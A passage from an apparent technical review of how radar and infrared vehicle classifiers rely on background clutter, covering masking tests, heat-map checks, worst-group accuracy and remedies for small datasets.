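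These shares cannot be used to predict how many answers would change if the vehicles were on different ground. They also depend on what replaces the hidden regions. Li and colleagues used noise rather than black because the radar shadow is already nearly black.

Li and colleagues also measured how much two regions contribute together beyond their separate contributions. In seven of the eight networks, this extra contribution was largest for vehicle and clutter. Belloni and colleagues' results fit this. Adding the separate gains from vehicle and clutter to the 10% for a blank chip would give 47%, but the two regions together gave 65%.

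### What the grass gives away

MSTAR's vehicles all stand on grass, so the network needs some subtler difference to tell them apart by their background. One candidate is the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it:

SCR = 20 · log₁₀(average target pixel ÷ average clutter pixel)

The result is in decibels (dB). The ratio is about 8 dB for a vehicle 2.5 times as bright as the grass and about 14 dB for one five times as bright. Li and colleagues found that the ratio varied between vehicle types but was similar in the training and test chips for each type. A network could therefore use the relative brightness of the grass as a clue to the vehicle's type.

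To test whether networks did so, Li and colleagues gave every chip a new ratio, drawn at random from the same range of 11 to 14 dB. They left the vehicle alone and multiplied the clutter by

α = 10^((old SCR − new SCR) ÷ 20)

Moving a chip from 8 to 14 dB, for example, halves the brightness of its clutter. Clutter's share of the credit fell after this change, which is evidence that the ratio is one cause of the problem. But networks with many adjustable settings still relied heavily on clutter. Rescaling the brightness keeps the pattern of the grass, so Li and colleagues suggest that these networks had also memorised its texture.

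The ratio depends on the vehicle as well as the ground, since a more reflective vehicle on the same grass has a higher ratio. Some of this cue may therefore be real evidence about the vehicle. But the cue is fragile, because damp or taller grass can change the ratio even when the vehicle stays the same.

Peng and colleagues trained six networks on ordinary MSTAR chips, then changed only the brightness of the clutter in the test chips. Dimming the clutter by about 30%, which raises the signal-to-clutter ratio by 3 dB, lowered accuracy by 24 to 63 percentage points, depending on the network. Brightening it by about 40% lowered accuracy by 35 to 73 points. The training images had no artificial variation, so these networks may be more sensitive to clutter brightness than networks trained on images with more varied brightness.

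In a third test, Peng and colleagues replaced the clutter with real clutter from MSTAR's larger scene images, recorded by the same sensor. Accuracy fell by 48 to 73 points from 96–98%. This is the radar experiment most like the background swaps in ImageNet-9, but it lacks an equivalent of Mixed-Same, in which the new background comes from another image of the same class. Some of the loss may therefore come from the editing itself. But the brightness tests, which insert no new background, also caused large losses.

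### Taking the vehicle out

All of these experiments used MSTAR, and most used smaller networks than are common now. A newer dataset with several kinds of ground might have removed the shortcut. Shaya checked this by repeating the background-only and target-only tests on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, mainly with ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Each chip was available in four versions:

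- The full chip was unaltered.
- In the background-only version, a black square covered the vehicle.
- In the target-only version, everything outside the square was black.
- The mask-position version was a plain map of where the black square would be, with no radar image at all.

Shaya used the same size of square for every chip in a test so that the square's size would not reveal the vehicle's, and used the mask-position version to check whether the square's location revealed anything about the vehicle. Shaya trained a separate network on each version and tested it on that same version, so the networks had already seen black areas in training. The results, averaged over three runs, measure how much information each version contains.

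| Input | MSTAR, 10 types | ATRNet-STAR, 40 types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full chip | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Mask position only | Not tested | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% on MSTAR comes from a frame of clutter only 16 pixels wide around the edge of the chip. A smaller square, which left a 32-pixel frame, gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9%. The useful information therefore extends beyond the ground next to the vehicle, where echoes bouncing between vehicle and grass might carry some sign of the vehicle's shape.

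The ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness cannot explain the result, because the vehicle is missing. Shaya also adjusted the contrast of each chip using only its visible pixels, which removes most differences in overall brightness. The likely cue is therefore the pattern of the clutter, or the way its brightness varies. Details of the MSTAR collection that might explain why the clutter differs between vehicle types are not public.

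One author and one main architecture are a narrow basis for this conclusion, but other evidence supports it. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch was weak, scoring 80.6% on full chips, but it still scored 61.8% with the same 16-pixel frame and 39.9% with an 8-pixel frame. Zhou and colleagues had already trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone in 2018 and reached over 40%. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports that three networks relied on the clutter around the vehicle even when the researchers cropped the chips closer to the centre.

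### How a varied dataset can keep the shortcut

The 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR is harder to explain. All 40 vehicle types appear in the city, factory and sandstone scenes, so recognising the kind of scene helps little in identifying the vehicle. The vehicle's position in the chip is also at most a minor clue, given the mask-position result of 5.2%.

A likely explanation is that the network recognises the particular patch of ground a vehicle stood on. Liu and colleagues write that they did not move the vehicles often, because it took time and money. They recorded each patch from several angles, and each view in four polarisations (orientations of the radar wave when it is sent and received). They then randomly assigned 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing.

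This split can put nearly identical images in the training and test sets. Each test chip has three companions that show the same vehicle on the same ground from the same angle, in the other polarisations. Shaya trained on 28,800 of the 68,091 official training chips. If the random split treated every chip separately, each companion had about a 30% chance of being in the training set, and about 65% of test chips had at least one companion there. Chips taken from other angles would add more views of the same ground.

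Shaya warns against randomly re-splitting the data because chips from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, but the official split used for the 63.3% result is also random. A fairer test would keep all chips from one parking place on the same side of the split. Until someone runs that test, the result is good evidence that ATRNet-STAR's standard score can come from the background, but weak evidence about how well clutter would identify a vehicle parked elsewhere in the same scene.

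### A change of scene

ATRNet-STAR also has an official scene-change test. Networks train on chips recorded on sandstone and bare soil, and the test chips come from the city, factory and woodland. Shaya ran this test on all four inputs and also measured accuracy on chips held back from the two training scenes.

| Input | Training scenes | New scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
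| Target only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Mask position only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Removing the background lowered the network's accuracy by about 2 points in the training scenes but raised it by 8 points in the new scenes. Accuracy rose in each new scene, from 23.9% to 32.5% in the factory, from 22.2% to 30.2% in the city and from 20.0% to 23.9% in woodland. Shaya found the same reversal with a model pretrained on radar images.

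The 8-point gain could arise in two ways. Unfamiliar ground may cause the network to misclassify test chips, or the network may have learned too little about the vehicles during training because the background was an easier cue. Because Shaya masked the training and test chips in the same way, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Either way, the background makes the network worse at recognising vehicles in a new scene.

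The training data also contain few examples that might weaken the link. The sandstone chips cover all 40 types, but the bare-soil chips cover only 11, so the other 29 types appear only on sandstone.

The reversal has not been measured on military vehicles. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are civilian cars, vans, buses and trucks. Most of MSTAR's public chips come from a single grassland location, so they cannot be used to test a similar change of scene. The evidence for military vehicles consists of experiments that digitally hide or replace the clutter.

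### Why most of the loss remains

Masking the background helped, but the network still misidentified more than two-thirds of the vehicles in the new scenes. Between the training scenes and the new ones, accuracy fell by 74 points on full chips and by about 64 on target-only chips. The starting scores are probably too high, because the chips held back from the training scenes may closely resemble chips in the training set. Even so, the background outside the square cannot explain most of the drop.

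The vehicle itself can look different in a new scene. Liu and colleagues explain that a building or tree can block the radar beam and weaken the vehicle's echo. A tall object nearby can also cause layover, in which its echoes land on the same pixels as the vehicle's. Masking the surroundings cannot recover a blocked echo or separate overlapping echoes.

A radar network can fail to recognize vehicles when the viewing angle changes. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network trained with the radar angled 15 degrees downward scored 22.4% at 60 degrees, even though the scenes were the same. Horizontal angles might also contribute to the scene-change result, because Liu and colleagues recorded the city at 5-degree steps and the other scenes at 30-degree steps. But the factory has the same spacing as the training scenes, and its target-only score was about 2 points higher than the city's.

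The target-only chips also still contain a lot of ground. The square is 80 pixels wide, while a typical box around the vehicle is 45 by 45 pixels. The box therefore fills only about a third of the visible area, and its corners may contain ground too. This ground could account for some of the remaining loss and some of the 87.3% target-only score in the standard test. A closer outline would help to separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the ground.

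Two open scenes may also be too few for a network to learn which parts of a vehicle's echo stay the same when its surroundings change. No published experiment has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the loss. Shaya, for example, could have trained on more scenes with tighter masks, but would still have needed enough views of each vehicle for a fair comparison.

Liu and colleagues' own results are similarly poor, with their ten networks scoring between 12.9% and 33.6% on the new scenes. The best was the network from *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, which also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. In woodland it scored 27.6%, while the six general-purpose image networks scored between 2% and 7%. Learning that separation may help, but the networks also differ in other ways.

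Training choices also affect the scores. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt scored 16.5% on the scene-change test, and Shaya's scored 22.8%. That 6.3-point difference is almost as large as the 8 points Shaya gained by removing the background. Shaya's gain is more convincing than a comparison between the two papers, because Shaya used the same training recipe with and without the background and the results varied little between runs.

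### The same fault with a different source

Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-9 experiments and Shaya's radar experiments both show that a network can learn to identify an object from images that don't contain it. Their percentages can't establish which kind of image causes more background reliance, because the experiments differ in other ways. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes, while the radar datasets have 10 and 40 narrow ones. The experiments also differ in how much background is visible and how similar the training images are to the test images.

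The main difference is that the link between object and background in ImageNet often reflects where objects are usually found, whereas in MSTAR it seems to be an accident of how the images were collected. There is therefore no reason to expect the MSTAR link to help a network recognize a vehicle on another patch of grass.

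## Which diagnostic tests carry over, and what must change?

Most of what researchers know about clutter in radar recognition comes from tests also used on photographs. These tests require separating an object from its surroundings without leaving traces of one in the other. This is hard in a photograph and harder in a radar chip, where the vehicle casts a shadow, radar signals bounce between it and the ground, and its presence affects how software scales the whole image. Infrared images may have similar problems, but published examples of such tests on infrared vehicle images are hard to find, so the points about infrared here are mostly inferred from how the cameras work.

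### Retraining and test-time masking

Masking means covering part of an image to test how well a classifier performs without that part. Researchers can mask both the training and test images to measure how much information about the class the visible part contains. They can also train a network on whole images and mask only the test images, which measures how much of that information the network uses.

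Xiao and colleagues give an example where the two approaches disagree. They tested several networks on the same ImageNet-9 backgrounds, with the object covered by strips of its surroundings. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Training images | Accuracy on backgrounds alone |
| --- | --- |
| Backgrounds alone | 50.3% |
| Ordinary photographs | 40.5% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 14.6% |

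The 50.3% shows that the backgrounds contain plenty of information about the class, but the network trained on random backgrounds barely uses it. A team that judged this network by the 50.3% would wrongly conclude that it relies on backgrounds.

The same caution applies to radar. Shaya retrained the network for each kind of masked input, so the 73.3% accuracy on MSTAR clutter shows that the background contains a usable shortcut, but not how much the network trained on full chips used it. Belloni and colleagues masked only the test chips, which does test a network already trained on full chips, but this method has a different weakness.

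### Unfamiliar blank pixels

Ordinary training images don't contain large blank areas, so a network trained on them may react to the blank itself as well as to the loss of what it covers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the picture black, most of its predictions had little to do with the picture.

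Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to retrain the ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, which made it much less sensitive to blanks. However, the retrained network may rely on the background less than the original did. The second was to use a vision transformer, which can process an image with the unwanted patches left out instead of filled in. A small vision transformer tested this way often kept its original answer even when large parts of the picture were missing, and it needed no retraining.

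Black is a particularly poor fill for radar images because the radar shadow is nearly black too. A blacked-out vehicle can look like more shadow, and blacking out the shadow itself hardly changes the chip. Belloni and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why their network did better when only the shadow was hidden than when other regions were hidden. They suggest filling the hidden region with values that follow the distribution of the clutter. In infrared, a black patch may look like a very cold object, or a very hot one if the display shows heat as dark.

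Leaving out patches should also work for radar, but 16-pixel patches are coarse for a vehicle about 45 pixels across, so removing them would either leave some of the vehicle visible or take out nearby ground. For a convolutional network, researchers can repeat the test with several fills, such as black, average clutter and random samples of clutter, and rely only on findings that hold for every fill.

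### Clues in the mask

A background-only test measures how well the surroundings predict the class. This works only if the image no longer contains any sign of the object, but the shape of the mask can be one. Xiao and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the larger ImageNet-9. It classified 55.8% of pictures correctly when a black silhouette covered the object, and 34.0% when a black rectangle did. The rectangle also hides more of the background, so the outline may not explain the whole difference.

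Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a more extreme case. They used heat maps to mark important pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on only the resulting masks, without the photographs, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

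In radar, a mask that follows the vehicle's outline would reveal its length and width. Shaya's fixed-size square avoids this. On ATRNet-STAR, a control that used only the square's position scored 5.2%, compared with 2.5% for guessing, so position can't explain the 63.3% score on backgrounds. Both precautions would work equally well for infrared, and a team that uses outlines can run a similar control by training a network on the outlines alone.

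Masks can also miss part of the vehicle. Belloni et al. and Li et al. both used SARbake, a set of outlines calculated from 3D models of the MSTAR vehicles. Li et al. note that some outlines don't fully match the radar image, so a few vehicle pixels may be counted as clutter. A square mask with a wide margin avoids this but also hides the ground closest to the vehicle.

Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by making the mask harder to see. They replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and added a little noise. This works because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. In a radar chip, speckle makes brightness vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so a smooth patch would probably stand out. Filling the mask with clutter copied from elsewhere in the same chip may work better, and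 it adds no information beyond what the visible clutter already contains.

### Traces in brightness and shadow

Masking a vehicle can leave a clue to its reflectivity in the background if the image chip was scaled first. Software often scales each chip so that its values fill a fixed range, and the brightest points are usually on the vehicle, so a more reflective vehicle makes the ground darker. Suppose the grass has a strength of 10 and the vehicle's brightest point has a strength of 100. On a scale from 0 to 255, the grass becomes about 26. If a more reflective vehicle peaks at 200, the same grass becomes about 13.

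According to Li and colleagues, the official tool for converting MSTAR chips into ordinary image files uses this kind of scaling and also enhances the contrast. Shaya's adjustment, based on the 1st and 99th percentiles of the visible pixels, cancels simple scaling but can't fully undo earlier contrast enhancement, so starting from the original radar measurements is safer. Infrared cameras often adjust brightness and contrast automatically, so a hot engine could darken the surrounding grass in the image in the same way.

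The radar shadow carries more direct information about the vehicle. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0% on MSTAR using only the shadow, so a background-only score that includes the shadow mixes evidence about the vehicle with evidence about the ground.

A large square may not hide all of a vehicle's shadow. With the radar angled 15 degrees downward, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of 2.5 ÷ tan 15° = 9.3 metres on flat ground, or roughly 47 pixels at MSTAR's pixel spacing of about 20 centimetres. The square in Shaya's 73.3% result extends 48 pixels from the centre, so the tip of a tall vehicle's shadow could still be visible outside it. The tip is unlikely to explain the whole score, but a better test would also hide the strip behind the vehicle, or measure vehicle, shadow and clutter separately.

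An infrared image can show a cool patch where a parked vehicle shaded the ground and a warm patch near its exhaust, and both may contain clues to the vehicle's shape.

### Showing only the target

A target-only test measures whether the vehicle's own pixels are enough to recognise it. In photographs, a careful cut-out usually contains the object and little else. In radar, it is harder to tell which pixels carry information about the vehicle, because some echoes bounce between it and the ground before returning and can appear in the area labelled clutter. Belloni and colleagues point out that these multipath echoes can contain information about the height of the vehicle's parts.

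A tight outline removes these echoes and the shadow, so it may make the vehicle seem less recognisable than it is. A square keeps more of them but also some ground, which may make the vehicle seem more recognisable than it is. Testing both gives a range of estimates. If the chips are large enough, researchers can also train a network on a square of bare ground of the same size from each chip. If that network does much better than guessing, the ground inside the target-only square is probably helping too.

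Retraining matters especially here because a chip showing only the target is mostly blank. Retraining probably helps explain why Shaya's retrained network scored 98.5% on the vehicle alone while Belloni and colleagues' network scored only 34%, although the networks and masks also differed.

### Moving a vehicle to new ground

A background swap measures how much a trained network depends on the surroundings while the object is still visible. MSTAR has no control like ImageNet-9's Mixed-Same set, but researchers could make one by pasting each vehicle and its shadow onto clutter from another chip of the same vehicle type. They could then compare the results with those for clutter from a different vehicle type.

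Without this control, the published drops in accuracy are hard to interpret. Shaya notes that Geng and colleagues found accuracies of 50–60% after swapping the clutter in MSTAR test chips, but the pasting may have caused some of those errors.

The control wouldn't fully solve the problem. Clutter from the same vehicle type may still contain some of the original vehicle's multipath echoes, which would help the network and exaggerate the effect of the ground. Taking clutter from further away would reduce this. A pasted vehicle also lacks the echoes it would share with its new surroundings and keeps the shadow it cast on the old ground, so a real vehicle beside a wall could look quite different from one pasted there. Pasted chips can show that a network uses clutter, but not how accurate it would be in a new place.

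Recording the same vehicle in both places is the most reliable check. Where that is too expensive, researchers can simulate the vehicle and the ground together. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga et al., 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, recommends using synthetic images for controlled experiments, changing particular conditions and observing the failures. It also warns that networks can perform differently on synthetic and real images. A failure might therefore come from the simulation itself, and even a few matching real recordings would help to check whether it does.

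In an infrared image, a pasted vehicle keeps the temperature it had when the camera recorded it. A vehicle recorded on a cold night and pasted onto ground recorded on a hot afternoon may look unlike any real vehicle, so both images should come from similar weather and times of day.

### Small groups and chance

Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the combination of object and background it handles worst. Measuring it requires no image editing, so it avoids the problems with masks and pasting and can work with any sensor, but it does require background labels and enough test images of each combination.

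Radar datasets often lack suitable background groups. MSTAR's standard chips all show grass, so they have no obvious groups. ATRNet-STAR has five scenes and 40 vehicle types, but only 142 of the 200 possible combinations exist because woodland and bare soil contain only 11 types each. Its scene labels may also be too broad if the network has learned to recognise individual parking places.

Even where a group exists, it may be too small to measure. Suppose a network gets 16 of 20 images right, or 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a percentage, is

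(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so 20 images are too few to tell whether the network is nearly reliable on this group or only slightly better than a coin toss. With 200 images at the same accuracy (160 correct), the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%.

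Choosing the lowest score biases the result downward, because some groups do badly by chance. The table shows the average worst-group score for a network whose true accuracy is 80% on every group.

| Number of groups | Images per group | Average worst-group score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 20 | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 59% |
| 40 | 200 | 74% |

A team that tests more scenes will therefore tend to report a lower worst-group score, even if the network does equally well everywhere. The team can reduce this bias by using half the test images to find the worst group and the other half to measure that group's accuracy. Publishing the number of images and the interval for every group also helps. A low score still matters despite the bias, because a small group may contain a real failure that only more images could confirm.

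These calculations assume that every image is an independent trial. The near-duplicate chips that Shaya warns about break this assumption, so 20 of them may provide far less information than 20 independent chips. It is safer to treat each vehicle in each parking place as one unit when estimating uncertainty. The ranges that Shaya reports show only the variation between three training runs tested on the same chips, not the uncertainty from having recorded only certain vehicles in certain places.

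### Can heat maps reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

A heat map colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a network's answer. It is quick to make and needs no new recordings, but it helps find shortcuts only if the colours reflect what the network uses and a person can recognise the shortcut in them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting a shortcut in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared only in images of one class. To check whether a network had learned it, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then moved more than 85% of those images to the shortcut's class, they counted it as a shortcut network. Normal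 networks moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared heat maps from four methods, using a similarity score on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Guided backpropagation behaved differently from the other three. The table gives the range of scores for the tag across the three kinds of image.

| Comparison | Guided backpropagation | Other three methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, compared with a map marking only the tag | 0.76–0.88 | 0.47–0.79 |
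| Shortcut and normal networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.64–0.75 | 0.32–0.42 |
| Shortcut and normal networks' maps of a tagged image | 0.68–0.73 | 0.45–0.68 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, compared with a map marking only the tag | 0.61–0.81 | 0.41–0.77 |

People could often use the maps to confirm a visible shortcut if they already knew to look at tagged images (first row). But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it (last row). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

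Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely not ready for use) to 5 (definitely ready). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Among those who weren't warned, the median rating of a shortcut network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network.

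With a warning, heat maps still produced a median of 3. Only TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept named in advance, lowered the median to 2. TCAV is therefore most useful to someone who already suspects a particular shortcut.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores were hard to interpret. In their test, maps of pure noise could score about as high as ideal maps. They instead tested whether a classifier could tell shortcut networks from normal ones by their heat maps. They trained 100 networks of each kind on simple computer-drawn shapes, trained the classifier on heat maps from 70 of each kind, and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each.

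The classifier was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did well on images without the shortcut, as long as they came from the class linked to it, scoring 84%, 90% and 86%. So the maps contained useful information, although Cardozo and colleagues say people often couldn't see it.

This is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' main finding. The classifier succeeded because it had learned from 70 networks known to use that shortcut. A radar team that doesn't know its network's shortcut has no such examples. MSTAR's clutter is also more like the blur or noise than like a small tag, because it has no distinctive shape and covers much of the chip.

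### Heat maps on radar images

With radar images, people also don't know what a good heat map should look like. If a network relies on background clutter, a correct map highlights the clutter, and a map that highlights only the vehicle hides the fault. Yet researchers sometimes judge a method by whether its maps highlight the target. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), for example, praises methods that accurately locate the target and says that when Grad-CAM, a popular method, highlights the background, the likely cause is radar's unusual way of forming images.

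The better check is to change the highlighted area and see whether the answer changes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-generated pictures, requires a map to do better on this check than the best trivial alternative, with a stated uncertainty and under more than one kind of change. No mapping method passed for a detector that labelled 96 of 100 edited pictures as real. Most of the methods passed for another detector, so a method that works for one network may not work for another. For MSTAR, a trivial alternative could be a map that always highlights the centre, where the vehicle always is.

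Methods that hide parts of an image also have the blank-pixel problem. Jain and colleagues tested a popular one, LIME, with eight fill colours. For a ResNet-50, the areas LIME marked as most important agreed between colours little more than random maps would. Hiding one small area at a time can also miss features that can replace one another. Belloni and colleagues moved a black square of 11 by 11 pixels across MSTAR chips and found no area that their network needed to recognise the ZIL truck. One possible reason they give is that the network could use another part of the truck whenever the square covered one.

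Planting a known shortcut tests the explanation method more directly. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a separate classifier at each level. A good explanation should assign less importance to the real features as the classifier depends more on the block. A radar team could do the same with a faint pattern in the clutter, which would be closer to the suspected problem than a visible block.

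Newer methods try to rely less on people inspecting single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares patterns across many maps to locate possible shortcuts, including ones that people may not be able to see. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) captions the images that a vision-language model ranks highest for a word, then looks for things that appear more or less often in them than in the whole collection. This can find associations that nobody listed in advance, but it needs a program that can describe the images, and captions are unlikely to capture the difference between two patches of grass seen by radar.

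### Credit for whole regions

Region attribution estimates how much each part of an image, such as the vehicle, shadow or clutter, contributed to a model's answer. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages heat maps within labelled regions across many photographs, and finds shortcuts even when they appear in only a small fraction of the images. If the heat maps are wrong, the averages can be wrong too.

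Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values for radar, which don't require a heat map, and treated the shadow as a separate region, which suits radar well. But each region's share depends on what fills the regions that are removed, and they found that neither noise nor black guaranteed a neutral starting score. They therefore reported each region's percentage share instead of its raw value. Repeating the calculation with different fills would show how reliable these shares are.

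Averages over vehicle types can also hide serious faults. In one of Li and colleagues' networks, the vehicle received 45% of the credit on average across all types. But for the four types that were dimmest relative to the grass, the vehicle's own pixels lowered the network's score for the correct answer.

### Assumptions and controls

| Test | What it assumes | Problem in radar or infrared | Control |
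| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background-only | No trace of the vehicle remains | Mask shape or position, brightness scaling and shadow or heat traces can reveal it | Fixed-size mask; train on the mask alone; rescale using visible pixels; treat shadow separately |
| Target-only | The visible area contains only the vehicle | Ground remains inside a square; an outline removes shadow and shared echoes | Retrain; compare outline and square; test a square of bare ground |
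| Background swap | Pasting does equal damage in both sets | Pasted vehicles lack echoes from the new ground or have the wrong temperature | Same-type and different-type swaps; some real recordings |
| Worst-group accuracy | Every group has enough independent images | Combinations are missing and chips are near-duplicates | Intervals by vehicle and place; find and measure the worst group on separate images |
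| Heat map | Highlighted areas affect the answer and people can interpret them | Clutter is hard to interpret, and blank pixels can distort maps | Change the highlighted area; compare with a trivial map; plant a known shortcut |
| Region attribution | Hiding a region has no side effects | Shares depend on the fill and the accuracy of the outlines | Several fills; results for each vehicle type |

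## Which remedies work with little data and no counterexamples?

Suppose a network learns from 100 images of a tank parked on gravel and 100 of a truck parked on a meadow. Peng and colleagues use this example to explain why a network might call any vehicle on gravel a tank. None of the images show the tank on the meadow or the truck on gravel. Group DRO and DFR give such counterexamples more influence, so they cannot help when there are none.

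A remedy has to add information that the images and their labels lack. That information can come from an outline of the vehicle, images of other ground, 3D models, or a person who checks edited pictures. Researchers have rarely tested these remedies on data with both a handful of images and only one site per vehicle, so most of the evidence covers just one of those conditions.

### From eight counterexamples to none

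Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared five remedies on very small sets of non-military images. For four of their five tasks, they drew 800 training and 200 validation images and made the shortcut match the class in 98% of them. This left only 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group.

The Squares task is a simplified background problem. The network has to decide whether a small red square is dark or bright, but it can usually get the answer from the background, because most dark squares are on bright backgrounds and most bright squares are on dark ones. In the other tasks, the shortcut is the strength of a watermark (for smiling faces), gender (for blond hair), the colour cast of a hospital's slides (for breast cancer) and size (for the maturity of ovarian follicles). The follicle set is small but less skewed,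 with 93 training images in its smallest group.

Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each task and then tried to correct it. The table shows worst-group accuracy on large or separate test sets.

| Task | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
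| Blond hair | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Breast cancer | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

DFR did badly in most of these tasks partly because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, refitted the network's last layer on 32 images it had already trained on. The network usually classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. With 372 images for the same step, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on follicles.

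P-ClArC and RR-ClArC compare images of one class with and without the shortcut, and find the direction in the network's features that separates them. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it. Both need only one class that appears both with and without the shortcut. A team with images of trucks on gravel and on meadow, but of tanks only on gravel, could in principle use the truck images to find the direction for gravel. No one appears to have tried this with military vehicles.

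Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes its own counterexamples:

1. An image generator, trained on the same small set, changes each image just enough to change the network's answer.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the edit changed only a shortcut, and the edited image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The network trains again on the larger set.

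In Squares, the generator might darken the background behind a dark square without changing the square, which produces one of the rare combinations. Delzer and Bender report that earlier work involving Bender used CFKD successfully even when the minority groups were empty. The other four methods cannot run if every class appears with only one version of the shortcut.

CFKD had the best average group accuracy in six of the nine tests, which included a second, differently skewed version of four tasks. But it failed on the second version of the breast cancer task, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which a team without counterexamples would not have. A person could be the teacher for photographs, but few people could tell whether a slightly altered radar chip still shows the same type of tank. CFKD also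 edits images from one class towards one other class at a time, so the ten MSTAR vehicle types would need 90 pairings.

Tuning is a problem for every method. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender found that this made their choice of settings unreliable. Without counterexamples, a team can't make this measurement at all.

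They also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps, but this worked consistently only for Squares. On the smiling faces, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. On one version of the tissue images, the clustering picked out a black bar at the edge of some slides instead of the colour cast.

### Split training for infrared images

If someone has outlined the vehicle in each training image, the network can learn from the vehicle alone. But a network trained only on cut-out vehicles may do badly when the background returns. Split training tries to solve this problem. Arif, Yong and Mahalanobis (2022), in *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery by Data Efficient Training*, describe three steps:

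1. They train one network in the standard way on images with the background removed.
2. They take a second network of the same design and give it the same images with their backgrounds. Instead of learning labels, its early layers learn to produce the same internal values as the first network.
3. They freeze those layers and train the rest of the second network to name the vehicles, again using images with backgrounds.

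In step 2, the training program minimises

average of (second network's values with background − first network's values without background)²

The first network's values can't depend on the background, because it received none. The second network can match them only by cancelling the background's effect on its own values. Its training requires no counterexamples, and once trained it can process images without the outlines.

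Arif and colleagues tested the method on synthetic infrared images of an armoured personnel carrier, a tank and a truck. Each vehicle appears in 18 combinations of background and heat pattern, from 360 directions at each of 6 elevations, for 38,880 images per vehicle. They held out three combinations for testing and checked by eye that the test backgrounds did not resemble those in training. In a second test, they replaced the background with a random solid colour. The results below are averages over ten runs, with the networks matched at their last feature layer.

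| Network | Held-out images, standard | Held-out images, split | Solid backgrounds, standard | Solid backgrounds, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple four-block network | 75.2% | 91.7% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| MobileNet | 73.6% | 74.3% | 67.6% | 80.2% |
| VGG11 | 72.8% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 86.2% |
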